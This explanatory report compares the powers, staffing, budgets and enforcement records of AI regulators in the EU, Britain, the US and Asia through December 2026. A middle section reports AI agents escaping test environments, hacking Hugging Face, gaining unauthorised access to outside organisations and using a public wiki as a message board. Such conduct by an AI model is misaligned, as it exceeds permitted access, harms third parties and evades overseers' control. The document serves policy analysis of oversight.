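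The order gives CAISSI only a small role, requiring the lead agencies to consult its parent agency, NIST. According to NIST, CAISSI's own mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, and it covers biological and chemical as well as cyber risks. Before the order, NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

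The White House obtained more promises on 29 September, when leaders of six companies signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the measures, which include internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no regulatory requirement for now, though it states that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

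The order expressly preserves the authority that American agencies already have under other laws, including under the export-control law that the government used against Anthropic in June.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not give any state agency the power to test a model or block its release.

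SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A company writes its own safety framework, but once the framework is published, the company violates state law if it doesn't follow it. The weakness is that a company can commit to very little in its framework.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

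Congress could take these powers away. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Justice Department has also intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on AI discrimination.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If the science ministry suspects certain violations, it can send officials to investigate, require the company to submit materials, and order it to stop or correct the violation. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

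Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. It obliges businesses to cooperate with government measures, and allows the state to investigate harmful uses of AI and to give guidance and advice. Under the statute alone, a company could ignore that advice, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction.

China can stop a service before the public uses it. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the leading chatbots need this permission to launch. Providers must also remove illegal content and retrain or adjust the model to prevent more of it. Regulators can make a provider explain its training data and algorithms,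 order it to suspend its service, and have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

These Chinese rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop models without offering them there. They mostly concern content that the state forbids. A regulator with the legal power to stop almost any chatbot does not necessarily test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

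### Fines compared with revenue

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year. That is about OpenAI's rate at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). If its turnover in the preceding year was also $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be

3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

A $1 million penalty in California would equal about ten and a half minutes of revenue, and South Korea's maximum about 13 seconds.

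Suppose the company could launch earlier and earn an extra $500 million by skipping a required safety evaluation. Under the deterrence formula, the maximum EU fine would deter it if it believed the chance of paying was above one in three. In California, a single $1 million penalty would not deter it even if the penalty were certain. A hundred separate violations would bring the total to $100 million, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue, still well below the gain.

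The EU ceiling is lower for a fast-growing company because the Commission counts the preceding year's turnover. If the same developer had earned $15 billion the year before, the maximum fine would be $450 million, or just over three days of its current revenue. EU competition law uses turnover from the year before the decision, and if the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, a slow investigation would raise the ceiling. A fine imposed one year later could reach $1.5 billion for the same violation.

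The maximum fine can also depend on what else a company sells. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising. A developer that sells only AI could face a far smaller maximum for the same violation with an equally capable model.

Losing the European market for a month could cost a large company more than a fine, so Article 93 and the interim measures may be a bigger threat to it than Article 101. The state penalties are too small to threaten a company of that size, but a lawsuit by an attorney general would still bring publicity and force the company to defend its conduct in court.

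The table compares each overseer's powers under the AI laws and orders described here and excludes powers under general law. Britain's row would change if Parliament passed the October clause.

| Overseer | Demand documents? | Test a model? | Stop a release? | Fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with access to weights if needed | Yes, including by urgent interim order | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
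| UK AISI | No | Only with consent | No | No |
| CAISSI | No | Only with consent | No | No |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | No | Only with consent | No | No |
| California | Reports that SB 53 requires | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Reports that the RAISE Act requires | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea | Yes, if it suspects certain violations | Can investigate the company | Can order it to stop a violation | Up to 30 million won |
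| Japan | Can ask, with no penalty for refusal | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | Requires a security assessment for many public services | Yes, for public services | Under other laws |

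## Staff, money and technical access

When the Commission's powers over AI developers took effect in August 2026, the two units that supervise those developers had 71 people between them. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff but cannot compel developers to do anything. CAISSI also lacks that power, and it gets about $10 million a year, less than the largest pay packages that AI companies give to individual researchers.

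### Seventy-one supervisors in Brussels

The AI Office as a whole is about twice that size. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, which examines how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower number for July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the New York Times put the unit at about 40 in September.

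The other supervising unit handles regulation and compliance. The combined figure of 71 for the two units comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The article also reported that the Commission had begun advertising contract posts and expected about 40 to open during 2027.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that these two units needed at least 200 people. They have just over a third of that, and would reach 111 if the Commission filled every new post and nobody left. Eight think tanks have since asked for the number of officials to rise from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech business site. Even if the safety unit got all the new posts, it would have less than half the staff the think tanks want. Both targets come from people who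 want stricter enforcement, so they are partly negotiating positions on the budget.

AI Founders expects a team of 36 to enforce selectively, so a company's main short-term risk is a complaint against it, not a random audit. Relying on complaints may be less of a weakness than it sounds. The AI Office has opened separate channels for the public, for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and for businesses that build on a provider's model. One engineer's tip could save the office months of searching, though someone with the right skills still has to check it. The number of companies is also small. Twenty-seven had signed the Code of Practice by mid-September 2025, which means between two and three supervisors for each, and most signatories do not train frontier models.

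### Pay, passports and procedure

The AI Office has struggled to hire the specialists it needs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, found recent job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. These salaries are good in most European sectors, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and a few have packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The EU's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more.

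Staff must also be citizens of an EU country, and the Commission feels pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this balance is an unwritten political preference, not a rule. It still narrows a pool of candidates that was already small because many European AI experts move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

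Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the post of head of the safety unit were both still empty in autumn 2025. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. A panel of 60 independent experts had also held its first meeting, which gives the office some expertise without more hiring.

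UK AISI avoided several of these obstacles. It can pay more than the civil service normally does, and it accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, credits a structure that freed it from much of Westminster's bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, although the AI Office had earlier recruited Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI.

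### What Britain spends

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. It can also give out over £15 million in research grants. In August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the Treasury spread this over three years, the institute's annual funding would rise by about 60%. The full sum equals 16 years of CAISI's current budget.

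Even UK AISI is small compared with the companies. OpenAI takes in about $50 billion a year, which amounts to UK AISI's annual £66 million every 15 and a half hours and CAISSI's $10 million every hour and three-quarters. The Treasury's announcement also included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The maximum is three times what Britain spends on UK AISI in a year, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

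### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for CAISI's 2026 budget range from $10 million to $15 million because some include part of a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. It appropriated the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The higher figure comes from IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the centre to have more money. IFP adds half of a $10 million loan for 2025 and 2026 from the federal Technology Modernization Fund.

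The loan's two-year period ended with fiscal year 2026, on 30 September. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The lower figure is therefore probably the current one.

Nearly everyone in Washington who has commented thinks this is too little. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient". He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also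 withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire.

IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it.

CAISSI's headcount is harder to establish. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page describes the teams as small and gives no total. On 30 September none of the six teams was hiring. The cost model that IFP used offers a rough guide. It allows $350,000 per employee for pay and overheads, and its further allowances for other costs, contractors and computing add about 30%. On those assumptions, the budget would support

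$10 million ÷ ($350,000 × 1.3) ≈ 22 people.

The true number could be higher, since junior staff cost less and other agencies can lend people. Applicants must be US citizens, and the centre, like the AI Office, has to compete with company pay. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", which might suit people who would not make a career in government.

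### What an evaluation needs

To find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government first needs specialists to design tasks that resemble the real work closely enough for the results to be meaningful. Some of the necessary knowledge is secret, so IFP expects these evaluations in the United States to involve the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. A good set of tests can be used for years before it needs a major update, so most of the engineering cost comes at the start.

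Testers then have to find out the most the model can do. This depends largely on the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, and they may have to try many arrangements to find the best one. Someone may also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to interpret the scores, since a model can score well by guessing or poorly because a question was faulty.

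Staff cost far more than computing in this work. In IFP's $84 million budget, computing accounts for a little under $6 million. A government controls how many posts it funds and whom it may hire, but the companies largely set the pay that qualified candidates can command. Computing is easier for a government to buy. UK AISI's public supercomputers are useful for its own research and for work on models that anyone can download, but a closed model normally runs on hardware the developer owns or rents.

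The developer also controls access to the model. It decides when testers first see a new model and how long they have with it. Only the developer can supply the version testers need to measure what the model could do without its safeguards. The Commission can now demand access, but American agencies have to ask for it. The cybersecurity agency CISA still did not have Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

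Another government can also disrupt an oversight body's access to AI models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that a September request from the White House about UK AISI led Anthropic to restrict the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, even though the institute's money, staff and computers had not changed. Access returned after Narayan lobbied for it.

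### Political backing

A testing body also needs its own government's permission to use what it finds. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director and to Kratsios on 26 June about reports that CAISI, as the centre was then called, had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. He cited a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, a week after the executive order that gave security agencies the leading role in testing. Budd supported a larger role for the NSA but pointed out that CAISI's published work had exposed security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and had helped American businesses avoid them. He asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible".

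The centre did not resume publishing. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still described the centre as no longer publishing its research. Some work with partners does appear. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark intended to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first from the company's partnership with the centre. But a benchmark is only a test, and the government has stopped publishing its assessments of how particular models performed.

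A public report is one of the few ways a body that cannot fine anyone can put pressure on a developer. If a bad result stays inside government, the developer has less to fear from customers and the press, but it may have more to fear from officials, since an agency with real power over the company could act on a secret finding. People also disagree about the centre's informal reporting line to the White House. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

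The centre also lacks a leader with the standing to resist. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

UK AISI has much stronger support at home. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the institute publish a letter on the growing risks from AI and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). The position in Brussels is less clear. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, worries about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act, and the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more. Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is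 "not on the level" he would like.

### Expertise without legal power

The figures for Britain and the EU support the common claim that the bodies with the most expertise have the least legal power. The American centre is an exception.

| Body | Staff | Money | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 250 in August 2025; now over 100 technical | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | None |
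| AI Office | Over 140, of whom 71 in the two supervising units | €46.5 million (2025 figure, perhaps not annual) | Strong |
| CAISSI | No published total; perhaps about 22 on $10 million | $10 million a year | None |

UK AISI has at least twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's safety unit has staff of any kind. CAISI has weak legal powers and a small technical staff. According to NIST's careers page, it has a reputation for technical excellence, and a small team can be very good, but it could not test many models at once. The NSA would support the general claim, since it has deep expertise in cybersecurity and only a voluntary role under the June order, but it does not publish the figures needed to confirm this. Three bodies are too few to establish a tendency, but the table does show that none of them has both strong legal powers and a large technical staff.

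Governments could try to combine the two. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, so British testers might one day help the AI Office examine a model. But if UK AISI's staff helped the Commission build cases, developers might tell the institute less.

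## What has been enforced against AI companies so far

From August to early December 2026, the European Commission used its new powers over AI developers only to ask questions, and announced no order or fine. Most of the measures that have visibly changed a developer's conduct came under older laws on privacy, online platforms and charities. An Italian court overturned the one large privacy fine on a frontier developer, €15 million, on appeal.

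An inquiry is weak evidence of a regulator's enforcement power, because opening one takes little more than a letter. An order tests whether the company will obey. A fine that survives appeal shows that the regulator had the law on its side and enough evidence and staff to win.

### The first questions under the AI Act

Reports date the Commission's first formal requests for information from 24 August to 1 September, and the earliest date is probably right. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported Henna Virkkunen saying that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The later dates are those of announcements. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn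 the following weekend, and the Commission discussed them again on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Based on the 24 August date, the AI Office took its first formal step 22 days after its powers began.

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the EU's letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the questions seem to have been about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

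The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Its questions covered how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission has not published the list of recipients. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. But Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, wrote in mid-September that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a letter, and that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. Virkkunen said she had left out some providers because the Commission already had a close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may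 therefore not have received letters in the first round.

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. To compel a reply under that law, the Commission must adopt a formal decision.

Under the AI Act, a provider must reply whatever the request is called, because Article 91 obliges it to supply the information and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. In practice, the Commission still seems to take a gentler approach. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a fine only after that.

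Under the European Commission's text of Article 91, each request letter must mention the fines for a bad answer but need not mention the fine for not answering. A company that read only the letter might wrongly conclude that silence was safer than a hasty answer.

### Agents that escaped from tests

The Commission's hardest case so far began with incidents during tests. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that an agent (a model working through a task on its own) had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

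Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen had told the Act's scientific panel a few days earlier that the office was asking, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

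Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and it defines a "provider" as a company that places a model on the EU market. According to a 虎嗅网 commentary, these definitions together may leave an unreleased model outside the Act's main duties, however dangerous it is. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". His remarks and the Commission's reply appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

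An unnamed Commission official conceded, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, the July hack would qualify because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The Commission would gain little by answering Scannell that the break-in counts as real-world testing. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the exemption for development does not cover testing "in real-world conditions". The agent did break into a real company, but the phrase most naturally describes a trial that a developer chooses to run outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI chose to have the agent do this.

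The European Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from both a model's development and its sale and use. A provider that learns during development that its model will be among the most advanced must also tell the Commission, so some duties clearly begin before release. Scannell could reply that a duty to notify does not bring every later test under supervision.

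OpenAI and Anthropic also sell other models in the EU. The Commission can ask how they secure and monitor those models, and under Article 91 it can request any information it needs to assess compliance. That plausibly includes an account of how a test went wrong. The dispute therefore matters less for the Commission's power to ask questions than for its power to impose a fine, which would require it to prove that a specific duty applied to the model that escaped. The exemption would be much harder to invoke if the company had released the model before the test.

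American states have begun to write laws that apply before an AI system is deployed. According to 虎嗅网's commentary, development is one of the triggers for an Illinois law, though the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

In November, four months after the hack, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It was still asking how many incidents there had been, as well as where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response, according to a report by Maximilian Henning that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Its scientific panel had warned in October that many incidents might go unreported.

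### Patience or reluctance

The Commission prefers discussions with developers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", to using its formal powers. These discussions began in August 2025, when the developers' duties took effect, a year before the Commission could compel anyone to answer. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue".

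The office may be escalating patiently. With OpenAI and Anthropic, it first accepted voluntary documents, then found them inadequate, then sent formal requests and followed those up. Each step gives the company a chance to put things right and adds to a file that the Commission could later defend in court. Sending the August letters mainly to companies outside the dialogue also gave those in it a reason to keep talking.

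The EU has gained access to AI models through cooperation, but has not yet visibly done so through its formal powers. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its earlier Mythos model before the Commission could demand anything.

Critics fear that the office is reluctant to use its powers. Before the powers took effect in August, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models without waiting for a major incident. The first six months end in early February 2027.

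The Commission also has a political reason to hesitate, because its first AI fine would very likely fall on an American company. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price".

The Commission has sounded less hesitant in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Cornelißen, this was the first time the Commission had publicly linked a recall to actual incidents.

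A late incident report could give the office a simpler first case than the Hugging Face hack. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when the Commission received it. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The office could check the dates without testing any model. It would still have to show that the incident was serious enough to report, and OpenAI might again object that the Act did not apply.

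So far the evidence suggests patience slightly more than reluctance, because the office moved to formal requests when it found the voluntary documents inadequate. If the answers to the November questions are poor and the office only asks again, its reluctance will be hard to deny. Demanding to test one of the models or opening formal proceedings would be much better evidence of resolve than sending another letter.

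### Italy's order and Italy's fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT more than three years before the AI Office had any powers. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak of users' data, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, and no way to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

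The Garante then listed what OpenAI would have to change. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks offline there. OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, a form for Europeans to object to their data being used for training, and an age declaration for Italian users. Other European authorities had started asking questions by then, so OpenAI may have been responding to the prospect of more bans as well as to the Italian one.

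The fine took far longer than the original order and achieved less. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI had already made its changes in April 2023, so the fine did not prompt them. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, about three years after the original order.

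South Korea's privacy regulator imposed a much smaller fine on OpenAI, 3.6 million won (less than $3,000), in July 2023 over the same data leak.

Italy's order against OpenAI worked partly because the company wanted to stay in the country. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within two days of its request, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. But a company that denies a regulator's jurisdiction is unlikely to redesign its product to satisfy that regulator. The Commission could face the same problem if it uses its interim measures against a developer with little business in Europe.

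### Grok's images

At the start of 2026, users of X were asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and it often did. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. On the day of the deadline, X limited image generation through Grok's account on the platform to paying subscribers, which ministers dismissed as inadequate. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

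Two days later, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The European Commission opened its own formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, after X had made its main changes. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* describes the case as the Commission using a digital law other than the AI Act to examine the risks of generative AI.

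X therefore changed Grok before any European regulator had fined it or ordered it to do so. The changes cannot be attributed to Ofcom alone, because Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 11 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of the second change, and British ministers were publicly discussing stronger measures. The changes were also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised images, including when they said the person pictured had not consented.

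Ofcom's powers were limited, much as the Commission's are with escaped agents. It could investigate X as a platform, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation in February that covers both X and xAI. The EU has since legislated on the problem directly, and Help Net Security reports that from 2 December 2026 the AI Act prohibits AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual content showing people who have not consented to it.

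### American demands, suits and one complaint

On 14 October 2026, the day Virkkunen announced in Dublin that enforcement had begun, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reported that the demands concerned safety incidents. Axios relied on one person familiar with the investigation. The FTC had confirmed two weeks earlier that it was investigating AI companies over potential harm to consumers. Its demands are compulsory, but it has to go to court to enforce them if a company refuses. The FTC sent OpenAI a similar demand in 2023 about false statements ChatGPT made about people, and announced no case over the next two years.

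Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) describes their claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

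A claim that a company misled its customers has an advantage over claims under most AI laws, because a court can compare the product with what the company said about it and need not decide how safe a chatbot ought to be. But a final judgment will probably take years, and both sides may prefer to settle.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had already obtained more from OpenAI without suing. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and it needed both states not to object when it restructured in 2025. They let the restructuring go ahead that October, after OpenAI agreed to conditions. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The states had this leverage because of old laws on charities and corporations, and because OpenAI wanted to restructure. They can't count on having it again, and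 they never had it over developers that were not charities.

California does not seem to have sued any company under SB 53, but in February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's own safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

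OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, so no one else can take the accusation to court under that law. If vague wording proves to be a good defence, developers will have a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

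Nothing in this record matches the speed of the export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June.

### The record to December 2026

The table puts inquiries and lawsuits first, then orders and binding conditions, then fines.

| Action | Legal basis | Time taken | Result | Observed change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU requests to more than 30 providers | AI Act, Article 91 | 22 days after the powers began | Formal questions, no announced finding | None visible yet |
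| EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Act, Article 91 | Reported about three months after the incidents | More questions in November, no announced finding | None clearly due to the requests |
| Ofcom investigation of X over Grok | Online Safety Act | A week from first contact | Formal investigation | X restricted image editing two days later, under pressure from several governments |
| EU investigation of X over Grok | Digital Services Act | Opened 26 January 2026 | Formal investigation | X had already made its main changes |
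| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Consumer protection law | About three months after the July incidents | Demands for documents | None visible yet |
| Suits by nine states against OpenAI | State law | Filed June and October 2026 | Claims before the courts | None clearly due to the suits |
| Complaint that OpenAI broke its own framework | SB 53 | Within days of the model's release | Apparently no suit by the state | None visible; OpenAI denied a violation |
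| Italian order against ChatGPT | EU privacy law | Obeyed within a day, over in four weeks | Service suspended, then restored | New privacy notice, objection form and age declaration |
| California and Delaware conditions on OpenAI | Charity and corporate law | Agreed October 2025 | Binding commitments | Nonprofit control kept; safety committee can halt releases |
| South Korean fine on OpenAI | Privacy law | Four months after the leak | 3.6 million won | None visible |
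| Italian fine on OpenAI | EU privacy law | 21 months after the order | €15 million, annulled in March 2026 | The main changes came before the fine |

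## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. No US AI safety law gave an agency the power to demand this. Lutnick relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries. He withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court appears to have decided whether it was lawful.

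### From the letter to the relaunch

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, offered to a much smaller group. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said that government officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

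The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

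The government was apparently worried about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in statute.

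On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic made three commitments in return, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a letter that Reuters had seen. It would

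- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for the government to ask
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

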